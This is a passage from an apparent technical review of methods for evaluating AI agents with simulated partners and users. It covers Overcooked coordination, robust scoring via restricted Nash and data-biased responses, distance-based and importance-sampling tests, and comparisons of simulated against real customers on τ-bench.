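| Held-out partner | Trained with early copies | Trained without them |
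|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An evaluator who used only the self-play agents would have seen the smallest difference. But the untrained partners were the same kind of agent as the untrained copies used in training, so the 8.6 is less impressive than it looks. The human proxy was a more independent test, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent did better with it than an agent trained with a similar cloned model.

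In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. The proxies had predicted the main results correctly. The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored highest with people too, training with early copies again made a large difference, and the agent trained with a cloned model again beat one trained only with itself. These were easy predictions because the gaps between the agents were large. The games with people were also shorter than those with the proxies, so the study is weak evidence of whether the proxies predicted the number of soups. Scores also missed some of what people cared about, since people clearly preferred the agent trained with a cloned model to one from a group of agents that had trained together, although they delivered about as many soups with each.

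All these tests took place in kitchens that the agents already knew. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) changed both the partner and the surroundings. In one of its games, two players earn a reward only if they meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved to new places, even with familiar partners. Agents trained in many layouts, but only with themselves, coped with new places but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners in varied layouts.

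Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play Overcooked in two kitchens. The agent trained with both kinds of variety scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable, even though it had not trained in either kitchen and the Fictitious Co-Play agent and three others had trained in them.

Zhang and colleagues also report cross-play scores, for which each agent plays with others trained with the same method. These partners are new to the agent, but they differ from one method to the next, and a method whose agents all learn the same habits will score well. The results with people are more convincing because every method's agents played with the same group.

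### How much weakness a population reveals

Instead of training an adversary, an evaluator can also look up which member of a population does best against the agent. In the rock–paper–scissors population, the strongest member against each bot won an average of 316.1 points per game. Lanctot and colleagues compared this with opponents trained to beat each bot, using two learning methods with four lengths of memory and keeping the best of the eight results. The trained opponents won an average of 420.3 points, so the population revealed 75.2% of the exploitability that training did. For most bots, the share was between 50% and 100%.

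This is a good result for a test that needs so few resources, but the share of the true exploitability may be lower, because the trained opponents observed at most the last ten throws. One bot follows the digits of pi, for example, and an opponent who knew that could win every throw. The 75.2% is also a ratio of two averages, so it depends mostly on very weak bots, such as one that always plays rock and loses all 1,000 points to any opponent who notices. Most importantly, programmers wrote many of these bots to find and exploit patterns in their opponents' play, so a population of polite simulated customers would probably reveal much less.

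### Varying the user's replies

Few companies can collect dozens of independently written customers. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, create variety within conversations instead. Their system, DIVERT, runs ordinary τ-bench conversations and saves the complete state before each user message. It then works as follows:

1. A language model chooses the user message that, if changed, would probably alter the agent's behaviour most.
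2. A language model writes three replacements that should keep the user's aim but challenge the agent.
3. The system compares numerical representations of the messages' meaning and keeps the replacement least similar to the original.
4. The conversation resumes from the saved state with the new message.

In one original conversation, the agent correctly refused to cancel a flight because it could not verify the customer's insurance. In the new branch, the customer supplied an insurance confirmation number and the agent cancelled the booking, although its records showed no insurance.

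With the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the agent, six ordinary conversations per airline task exposed failures in 40 tasks and used about 1.1 million tokens. Four ordinary conversations and two branches per task exposed failures in 42 tasks and used 985,000 tokens. The gain is modest, and little of it comes from choosing the least similar reply. In a comparison averaged over three domains, choosing that reply raised the number of tasks with an exposed failure from 80 to 81, while twelve ordinary conversations per task exposed failures in 78.

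DIVERT is better suited to finding failures than to estimating how common they are, because it selects critical moments and prompts for challenging replies. The simulator may also have caused some of the failures. A language-model judge rated about 25% of the branched messages as missing the user's intent, compared with 28% of the original messages.

### Averages, worst partners and near-duplicates

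An evaluator can combine the scores from different partners by taking a weighted mean (as with the refund shop's customers), the worst score, or the average of the lowest tenth. Suppose the two invented sellers meet 50 buyers, of whom 30 are eager, 16 patient and 4 proud.

| Summary | Firm agent | Flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 61.6 | 50.6 |
| Lowest tenth (five buyers) | 16 | 41 |
| Worst buyer | 10 | 40 |

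The mean score suits a company that makes many small deals with buyers like those in the test. The worst score matters more if other buyers can profit by copying the one who beats the agent. The lowest tenth of scores is a compromise that shows whether the agent does poorly with a minority of partners, without letting one unusual partner determine the result.

The worst score is also the most sensitive to chance. Nobody can expect to beat a rock–paper–scissors player who chooses at random, yet the most successful bot appeared to win 9.31 points per game against one. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this partly to picking the highest of many noisy results.

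Each player's rank depends on its mean score minus its loss to the opponent that beats it by the most. Phasenbott has a higher mean than Biopic (232.25 points against 196.36), but its worst loss is also larger (111.71 against 36.66), so Biopic ranks third and Phasenbott seventh. This ranking weights the two measures equally. If the worst loss had less than about 48% of the weight of the mean, Phasenbott would rank above Biopic. Greenberg, the top bot, would rank above five of the others under any weighting, because it does better than they do against every opponent.

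Adding near-duplicate partners can change the mean even if no one chooses new weights. With one buyer of each type, the flexible agent led 46.7 to 43.3. If the evaluator adds a second, identical eager buyer, the firm agent leads 52.5 to 48.75, although neither the agents nor the real customers have changed. Each agent's worst score stays the same. A tournament between AI models has this problem whenever one company enters several similar versions of a model.

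Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in a population differ by comparing their choices in the same situations:

D = H(average of the partners' action probabilities) − average of H(each partner's action probabilities)

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. D is zero if all the partners choose actions with the same probabilities, and it rises as those probabilities diverge. One population, built by a method that rewards diversity, had a D of 0.200 in one of the kitchens. But its two most similar partners had a D of 0.005 between them, so they were practically the same partner. An evaluator who finds such a pair can remove one of them or split a single weight between them.

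Giving distinct partners equal weight is still a guess about who the agent will meet. An evaluator with no records of those encounters can at least report the mix of partners at which the ranking changes. The firm agent gains 25 points more than the flexible one from each eager buyer and 30 fewer from each proud one. So if patient buyers are rare, the firm agent is better only when eager buyers outnumber proud ones by more than six to five.

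## Combining a fitted model with a worst case

Most companies know only some things about the people their agent will meet. The refund shop might have 500 recorded conversations in which the old agent asked for an order number, four in which it asked for a photo of damaged goods, and none in which it offered store credit. A model fitted to these records can reliably predict how customers respond when asked for an order number, but its predictions about photos are unreliable and those about store credit are guesses. An evaluator who accepts the model's average treats these guesses as facts, but reporting only a worst case would ignore the evidence from the 500 conversations.

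The argument for combining a fitted model with a worst case is that an evaluator should trust a learned response model only as far as its data support it, and be pessimistic about the rest. Game theorists have done this by mixing the model with an adversary. Statisticians look for the worst behaviour within a chosen distance of the model. Engineers who test self-driving cars stage dangerous situations far more often than they occur in real driving, then correct the results for how rare those situations are.

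### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, wanted poker programs that could profit from an opponent's habits without relying on them completely. Suppose a player has a model of an opposing program and expects its new version to play 75% of hands as before and the rest in any way at all. The method models this with a hidden coin toss at the start of each hand. With probability p, the opponent follows the fitted model, σ_fit. Otherwise it can play its best response to the player's strategy.

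The player's best strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. If p is 1, it is a best response to the model. If p is 0, it is an equilibrium strategy, which is safe against every opponent but makes no special use of this particular opponent's mistakes.

Johanson and colleagues designed the method for choosing a strategy, but the same mixture can score an agent that already exists. The agent's result against the model doesn't depend on what the free opponent does, so in a zero-sum game the free opponent just does as much damage as possible. The score is

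J_p(π) = p · J(π, σ_fit) + (1 − p) · V(π)

where V(π) is the worst-case value. The evaluator tests the agent with the fitted model, searches for its worst counterpart, and takes a weighted average of the two results. Outside zero-sum games, this formula still treats the free counterpart as an enemy, even if real counterparts would gain nothing by causing harm.

Suppose agent A earns 10 against the model and 0 at worst, while agent B earns 8 and 5.

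| p | Agent A: 10p | Agent B: 8p + 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 5/7 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 7.7 |

A is preferable only if 10p exceeds 5 + 3p, so p must be greater than 5/7, or about 71%. Most evaluators could not defend an exact value of p, but they can report this threshold. The company then only has to decide whether its trust in the model is above 71%.

The threshold is sensitive to the quality of the search. If the search missed B's worst counterpart and B's true worst case is 2 instead of 5, the threshold falls from 5/7 to 1/2.

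The mixture can also hide a reasonable compromise. Agent C earns 9 against the model and 2 at worst. Neither A nor B beats it on both measures, but no value of p puts it first, because sending half of the customers to A and half to B would earn 9 against the model and at least 2.5 at worst. A company that can use only one agent and needs a worst case of at least 2 should still choose C, so the evaluator should publish both scores and not just the mixture.

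The poker experiments show why scoring a strategy only against the model is dangerous. Johanson and colleagues built strategies to beat particular bots and played each strategy against eight bots. For the restricted Nash responses, they chose p so that exploitability was about 100 small bets per 1,000 hands. A small bet is the fixed bet in the first two rounds. The table gives winnings in small bets per 1,000 hands for four of the target bots.

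| Target bot | Best response: against target | Best response: average against other seven | Restricted Nash response: against target | Restricted Nash response: average against other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |

The best response to A60 would have looked far better than any other strategy in a test against A60 alone, but it lost to all seven other bots. The restricted Nash responses gave up some of the winnings against A60 and avoided most of those losses. However, a near-equilibrium strategy that used no model won an average of 46–59 against the same sets of seven bots, more than any of the restricted Nash responses in the table.

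Later work has mostly made such strategies easier to compute. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2014) samples parts of the game instead of going through all of it. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) looks only a few moves ahead but still uses the model for what happens afterwards. An evaluator with a fixed agent does not have to find a strategy, so the remaining difficulties are searching for V(π) and choosing p.

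### Data-biased response

Using a single p assumes that every part of the model is equally reliable, which can go wrong. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) fitted a model to a million games played by one bot, then computed restricted Nash responses with increasing values of p. The strategies won more against the model but did markedly worse against the bot itself. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the strategies both easier to exploit and less profitable.

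The model was wrong where data were scarce. In situations where the bot had never acted, the model simply assumed that it would call, and in situations with only a few observations, the recorded frequencies were unreliable. Johanson and Bowling therefore gave each decision point h its own level of trust, c(h), which depends on n, the number of times they had seen the opponent act there:

σ(a | h) = c(h) · σ_fit(a | h) + (1 − c(h)) · σ′(a | h)

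Here σ′ is the adversary's choice. Johanson and Bowling call the best strategy against this mixture a data-biased response. They tried several rules for c(h), each with an upper limit c_max. The table shows three of these rules applied to the refund shop, with c_max = 0.9.

| Rule | Order number (n = 500) | Photo (n = 4) | Store credit (n = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trust below 10 observations, then c_max | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
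| Trust rises steadily until n = 10 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0 |
| c_max · n / (n + 1) | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0 |

All three rules avoided the problem in poker, even with c_max = 1. A cruder rule that gave full trust after a single observation did not, so small samples were causing errors, as were missing samples. The second rule gave useful strategies with anything from 100 to a million recorded games, although with 1,000 or fewer the gain over an equilibrium strategy was very small.

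With c_max = 1, the third rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary observation at each decision point and letting the adversary choose what it was. After four real requests for a photo, the imaginary observation makes up one-fifth of the evidence. After 500, it makes up only 1/501 and has little effect.

To score a fixed agent, the evaluator searches for the σ′ that gives the lowest J(π, σ). The model and the adversary can alternate within a conversation, so the score is no longer an average of two test results. The evaluator can run an ordinary adversarial search in which the adversary's choice takes effect with probability 1 − c(h) and the model acts otherwise. Even a high trust level can give the adversary plenty of influence. If c(h) = 0.9 at each of ten customer turns, the adversary's choice takes effect at least once in about 65% of conversations.

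The method also penalises agents for doing anything new. If a new refund agent offers store credit, the adversary completely controls the customer's response, so the offer will look like a bad idea even if most customers would welcome it. This caution may be right for an untested offer of money, but it will also hold back harmless improvements.

A further problem is that hardly any two conversations are identical. For poker, Johanson and Bowling treated similar hands as the same, which gave them many observations of each situation. An evaluator would have to group messages in a similar way. If the groups are too broad, the counts will be high and the fitted model will be trusted more than it should be. If they are too narrow, nearly every count will be zero and the result will be close to an ordinary worst case.

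### The worst behaviour within a chosen distance

Both of these methods allow for some share of completely hostile behaviour. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, consider this too conservative when the model is fairly reliable, and suggest studying opponents who differ only slightly from the model. They show that if the opponent has N options, no payoff is larger than M in absolute value, and each of the model's probabilities is wrong by less than δ, the expected score is wrong by at most M · N · δ. With five options, payoffs of up to 10 and errors below 0.02, the error in the score is at most 1.

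An evaluator can turn this into a test by taking every behaviour within a distance r of the fitted model as the uncertainty set, often called a ball:

V_r(π) = min J(π, σ) over all σ with D(σ, σ_fit) ≤ r

D is a measure of distance and r is the radius. If r is 0, the result is the ordinary score against the model. As r grows, the set includes more harmful behaviour, until the result equals the worst-case value over all behaviours.

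In the refund shop example, D is the share of customers who would have to change type to turn one population into another. Starting from the launch population, the worst change is always from cooperative to strategic, as long as cooperative customers remain. Each such change lowers the success rate with that customer by 80 percentage points for the original agent, but by only 20 for the cautious agent from the earlier example.

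| Radius | Worst population: cooperative / terse / strategic | Original agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 / 15 / 5 | 80% | 77.5% |
| 0.1 | 70 / 15 / 15 | 72% | 75.5% |
| 0.3 | 50 / 15 / 35 | 56% | 71.5% |
| 0.95 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 10% | 60% |

The cautious agent has the better guarantee once r exceeds 0.042. A company that wants the better guarantee should therefore prefer the cautious agent if it thinks more than about 4% of its customers might turn from cooperative to strategic.

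A year after launch, the population had moved a distance of 0.3, and the original agent's success rate had fallen to 62%. A radius of 0.3 would have correctly guaranteed a success rate of at least 56%, while a radius of 0.1 would have guaranteed at least 72%, ten points above the actual rate.

The choice of distance also affects which behaviour the worst case can include. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of σ from σ_fit is infinite if σ includes any behaviour that has zero probability under the model, so a ball based on it excludes that behaviour. Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the amount of probability that has to move by how far it moves. It allows behaviour missing from the records, and small departures from recorded behaviour count for less than large ones.

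Wang, Gao and Zha use records of an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. For each situation, they place a ball around the recorded probabilities of what happens next, which in a conversation would include the customer's reply. If the world is stable, the records differ from the truth only by sampling error, so the radius for a situation with n observations can be proportional to 1/√n, and four times as much data halves it. The new policy's lowest and highest scores under the probabilities in the balls form a confidence interval for its true score.

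More data cannot determine the radius if the future differs from the past, because even an infinite log of last year's customers would not show how far next year's will differ from them. Wang, Gao and Zha therefore fix the radius in advance when conditions may change. More data then only make the estimate of the worst value within that radius more precise.

Their experiments illustrate both situations with two small simulated problems, maintaining a machine and treating patients. In the stable version, the machine had only ten states, yet the 95% intervals could still be too narrow with 200 recorded runs of 300 steps each. In the changing version, they altered some of the probabilities slightly between the records and the future, then tuned the radius until the worst value fell below the policy's true future score. No evaluator could do this in practice, because that score is what the evaluation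 is meant to estimate.

An evaluator could instead measure how far the customer population moved in each past year and use the largest change as the radius. This assumes that next year will be no more unusual than the years on record. It also ignores that strategic customers will probably shift further when the agent is easy to cheat. If they do, the original refund agent would need a larger radius than the cautious one.

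### Rare failures and importance weights

A ball bounds how bad the outcome can be, but a company may want to know how often a particular failure will occur. If the failure is rare, ordinary simulation with a fitted model can take millions of trials to produce enough examples. Importance sampling can avoid most of those trials by drawing dangerous behaviour more often than it naturally occurs and giving each resulting failure a smaller weight.

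If P(x) is the probability of a trial x under the fitted model and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate from n trials is

(1/n) · Σ failureᵢ · P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where failureᵢ is 1 if trial i failed and 0 if it did not. On average, this gives the same answer as ordinary simulation with the fitted model, provided that the test can produce every failure that the model can.

Suppose a certain behaviour has a natural frequency of 1 in 10,000. The evaluator draws it in half of 1,000 trials, where it causes 100 failures, and nothing else causes any. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is

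(100 × 0.0002) / 1,000 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000

The usual 95% interval is about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 5.5 million trials to be as precise.

But if the true frequency of the behaviour is 1 in 1,000, the true failure rate is 20 in 100,000, far outside the interval. The 1,000 trials would not reveal the mistake, and running more would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The evaluator should therefore also report that the behaviour caused failure in 100 of 500 trials, or 20%. Anyone with a better estimate of the frequency can multiply it by 20% to get the failure rate without rerunning the test.

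### The driving tests

Human drivers in the United States have an accident about once every 479,000 miles on highways, so a self-driving car in realistic simulated traffic almost never crashes. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, used importance sampling to make crashes common enough to count. Their test works as follows:

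1. Records of real driving in Michigan supply the probability of each manoeuvre in each situation, such as braking or changing lanes.
2. At each step, the system estimates how likely each possible manoeuvre by a nearby car is to cause a crash, and multiplies this by the manoeuvre's natural probability.
3. The car with the highest result becomes the challenger. With probability ε it still drives naturally, and otherwise it picks a manoeuvre in proportion to these products.
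4. All the other cars drive naturally, and each crash receives the weight P/q.

The system changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the car under test. Changes must be rare because their weights multiply. If a test alters 20 manoeuvres, each with a weight equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the product varies so much that 1,000 trials carry about as much information as 12 ordinary ones, compared with 800 if the test alters only one.

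Feng, Yan and colleagues tested two simulated vehicles. To match the precision of ordinary simulation, they needed about 87,000 tests instead of 44 million for the first vehicle (roughly 500 times fewer), and about 23,000 instead of 141 million for the second (roughly 6,000 times fewer).

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) replaced the hand-designed rule for choosing manoeuvres with a neural network. Most driving contains no information about crashes, so they trained the network only on critical moments. They then tested a real car surrounded by virtual traffic on two test tracks. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each in natural traffic.

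Feng, Sun and colleagues describe the results as unbiased, meaning that the expected crash rate is the same as in their model of natural traffic. It would match the rate on real roads only if that model were right. The 2021 version of the model assumed that all cars choose their manoeuvres independently at each step, and it used records from dry roads in daylight. Its speeds and distances between cars closely matched the records, but this is little evidence that it gets rare manoeuvres right. The records contained about 14,000 lane changes, so a type that makes up 1 in 10,000 of them would appear only once or twice, and its estimated frequency could easily be several times too high or too low.

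The 2021 test used simple stand-ins for the car under test to predict which manoeuvres are dangerous. A poorly matched stand-in makes the test less efficient, because trials are wasted on manoeuvres that the real car handles easily, but the weights still keep the average correct. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) addresses this by adjusting the sampling to the particular vehicle under test.

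### Assumptions and use with language-model agents

The methods answer different questions, so an evaluator may need more than one.

| Method | What the result means | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Nash mixture | Expected score if the model holds with probability p and the worst happens otherwise | p is not too high, and the search found the worst counterpart |
| Data-biased mixture | Lowest score if trust in the model depends on the number of observations | Well-recorded situations will go as before |
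| Distance-based set | Lowest score within radius r of the model | Future behaviour stays within r |
| Importance weights | Average failure rate under the model | The model gives the right frequency for dangerous behaviour |

Only the importance-weighted result estimates average performance. It is also the most vulnerable to errors in the fitted model, because it includes no allowance for them.

None of the works discussed here applied its method to a language-model agent. Johanson and colleagues, and Johanson and Bowling, used poker; Milec and colleagues used poker and battleship; Wang, Gao and Zha used two small decision problems; and the importance-sampling studies used vehicles.

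The restricted Nash mixture would be the easiest to adopt, because it needs only two scores that many evaluators already have. In Sharma and colleagues' restaurant and travel tasks, gemini-3.8-flash's pass^4 was 0.096 higher than kimi-k2.6's with the standard simulated user, but 0.048 lower with the harshest hand-written one. If each task has the same kind of user in all four trials, gemini-3.8-flash scores higher on the mixture whenever p, the probability of the standard user, is above 1/3. But the standard user was a prompted simulator, not a model fitted to customers, and with 50 tasks the smaller gap could be due to chance.

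Distance-based sets are also practical when, as in the refund example, the evaluator has a score for each type of customer and is unsure only about the mix. Importance weights would need more work. Nakash and colleagues' DIVERT already picks critical moments in a conversation and inserts challenging replies, but it does not weight the resulting failures by how often users would send such replies. A model like UserLM can calculate the probability of a message, but that probability depends heavily on the exact wording, so the weights would vary wildly. It would probably work better to weight failures by an estimate of how often customers engage in a given kind of behaviour, such as giving a false confirmation number.

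## Do results with simulated users hold for real people?

Suppose the refund shop has run a thousand simulated conversations. It might conclude that its agent will succeed with 80% of customers, that the agent is better than last year's version, or that most failures come from paying out too early. These are claims about the level of success, the ranking of agents and the kinds of failure. One can hold for real customers even if the others don't, and the shop can find out which ones hold only by running some of the same tests with people.

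Two research teams have done this with τ-bench. Both kept the benchmark's scoring and had people play the customers.

### Eighteen tasks in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent throughout and first varied only the simulator. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% when Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Jain and Sandhu later found a much wider range with seven simulators and a different agent.

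For the comparison with people, the researchers picked 18 retail tasks. They first ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o playing both agent and customer, and sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by the number of successful runs, from zero to five. They then took three tasks from each level and removed the names and personality directions, so that participants would write in their own way. Each participant did four tasks. They came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups.

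On the 18 chosen tasks, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants and 50% of those with simulated customers, an overall gap of about five points. The simulated rate was exactly 50% because the researchers had taken equal numbers of tasks from success levels running from 0% to 100%. The 67–76% above is not comparable because it covers all 115 tasks. When the researchers reran the 18 tasks and told the simulator to be less polite, the simulated rate was 46.7%, so the gap between simulated and real customers is not much larger than the difference between two versions of the same simulator.

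An overall average can hide errors that cancel out, so Seshadri and colleagues also calculated a calibration error:

E = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users on the same tasks, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. For US participants, E was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with simulated users, and only 39.0% on tasks where its success rate with simulated users was 60%. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that testing with simulated users underestimates agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones.

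### How a perfect simulator would score

Part of that error comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. Even a perfect simulator, which gave the agent the same chance of success on every task as people do, would show some of this error, because five runs are too few to measure that chance. An agent with a 20% chance will fail all five runs about a third of the time, which puts the task in the 0% level. When real people take the simulator's place, the agent will sometimes succeed, so the simulator will seem to have been too harsh. At the 100% level, the simulator will seem too lenient for the same reason.

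The size of this effect depends on how difficult the tasks really are. If the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a task with c successes in five runs has an expected success rate of (c + 1)/7 in new conversations.

| Successes in five simulated runs | Simulated rate | Expected rate with people | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 14 |
| 1 | 20% | 29% | 9 |
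| 2 | 40% | 43% | 3 |
| 3 | 60% | 57% | 3 |
| 4 | 80% | 71% | 9 |
| 5 | 100% | 86% | 14 |

Even with a perfect simulator, the average gap is 8.6 points. With only three tasks at each level, chance differences between tasks would raise the expected error to about 11 points. These figures are somewhat lower if most tasks are very easy or very hard, but a calibration error of 15.1 clearly includes a good deal of noise.

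The same reasoning explains another of the study's results. After the change in politeness, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. Seshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that the levels are sensitive to the prompt, but under the assumption used for the table, repeating the five runs with the original prompt would also move about 11 tasks.

The underestimate on the hardest tasks is therefore weak evidence against the simulator, since a simulated rate of 0% can only be wrong by being too low. The 39.0% on tasks with a simulated rate of 60% is more informative, because sorting alone would produce about 57%, but it is based on only three tasks. An evaluator can avoid most of the effect of sorting by using one set of simulated runs to sort the tasks and a fresh set to measure the success rate at each level.

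### Differences between groups of people

The comparison between dialects is more reliable, because both groups did the same tasks and their success rates do not depend on how the researchers sorted them. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white participants who said they mostly used Standard American English, and in 39.4% of those with Black participants who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues estimate that the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for the first group. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points, but only 22 of them were speakers of African American Vernacular English.

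Calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of standard English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American English. The first is close to what a perfect simulator would get, and the second is well above it. For this agent and these tasks, the simulated customer was therefore a reasonable substitute for the first group but a poor one for the second, and no single simulated success rate could have been accurate for both.

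The study can't show why the agent did worse. Average message length was almost the same in the two groups. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as returning the wrong item, in conversations with speakers of the African American variety (39.0% compared with 25.2%). Differences between countries were smaller and statistically unclear.

Giving the simulator a typical first name and a home city from each country did not reliably reduce the calibration error, which fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. The researchers sorted the tasks again each time, so some of these changes are probably noise.

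### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues ran the larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*. They used all 165 of the original retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and recruited 451 US residents to play the customer. Three separate groups each covered every task once, which produced 495 conversations. Thirty-one language models then played the customer in the same tasks. Four of these models had been specially trained to imitate users or people.

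The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave higher rates, up to 77.8%, while all four specially trained ones gave lower rates. With 495 human conversations, the standard error is about two points, so chance can't explain a 14-point gap, although picking the highest of 31 results slightly exaggerates it. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to remove conversations in which participants had not played their parts properly. This is sensible quality control, but it may have removed some of the careless people an agent would meet in deployment, making the human customers look easier to serve than they are.

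Zhou and colleagues explain the gap by the way simulated customers behave. The table compares people's messages with those of two simulators.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o | UserLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | – |
| Polite expressions | 15.3% | 49.0% | – |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Expressions of certainty | 1.0% | – | 10.6% |
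| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | – |

In one retail task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, a human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent failed to find the account and asked again, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote the same details in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. When an agent pulled up the wrong airline booking, a human participant only repeated that it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

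These differences plausibly make the agent's work easier, but the study did not vary them separately, so it can't show which of them raises the success rate. The counts are also rough because they come from searching the whole conversation for listed words and patterns. As a result, the measure of customers' reactions to errors includes messages that did not follow an error.

Simulated customers are also poor at maintaining a mistaken view. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares real and simulated replies to an assistant that has just agreed or disagreed with something the user said. In one example, the assistant went along with a user's argument about black holes. The real user restated the argument, while the simulated user began to dispute the position it was supposed to hold. Shop customers are often sure of something false, and a simulator that corrects the mistake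 will not test how the agent deals with such customers.

### The User-Sim Index

To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou and colleagues combine six scores in a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

Index = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 · (1 − E) + R) / 6

D₁ to D₄ cover communication style, how the customer gives information, how the customer asks for or gives clarification, and reactions to errors. R measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. E is the calibration error, now written as a fraction.

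Each D is an average over several features. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

A perfect match scores 100. Very short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7. Polite messages made up 49.0% of GPT-4o's and 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48.

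The calibration error is a better measure here than in the 18-task study. Zhou and colleagues sort tasks by the agent's average success across all 31 simulators, so one simulator's chance results don't determine how a task is sorted. They also compare the three groups of people with one another, which shows how much error to expect between two sets of real customers.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
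|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's writing is very unlike a customer's, but its calibration error is the same as the error between groups of people. GPT-4o is nearly as good on outcomes and also poor on style. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest index of the 31 simulators but a larger calibration error than either. An evaluator who only wants to estimate the agent's success rate may therefore get a less accurate estimate by choosing the simulator with the highest index.

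This happens because the index mostly measures style. Outcomes make up one-sixth of it, and the outcome score varies little between simulators. Excluding the much older GPT-3.5-turbo, it ranges from 78 to 92, while the score for giving information ranges from about 20 to 89. Some of the features in the index, such as how often customers use dashes, probably have no effect on the agent.

A low calibration error doesn't prove that a simulator is accurate either. Each group of people had only one conversation per task, or about 33 for each of the five difficulty levels if the tasks were evenly spread. With so few conversations, two groups of identical customers would differ by about 0.08 through chance alone. The simulator with an error of 0.081 therefore did about as well as this study could detect, but one that was wrong by five points might score just as well. Larger errors are easier to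 rule out because the calibration error can't be smaller than the difference in overall success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall rate must be within about eight points of people's, while the simulator that gave 77.8% must have an error of at least 0.14.

The index also has a realistic upper limit. People score 92.7 against other people because samples differ. If those differences are all due to chance, a perfect simulator with very many runs would differ from each group by about 1/√2 times as much as the groups differ from one another, which gives a score of roughly 95. A claim of 95 or more would mean that the simulator was practically perfect or that its developers had fitted it to these particular conversations.

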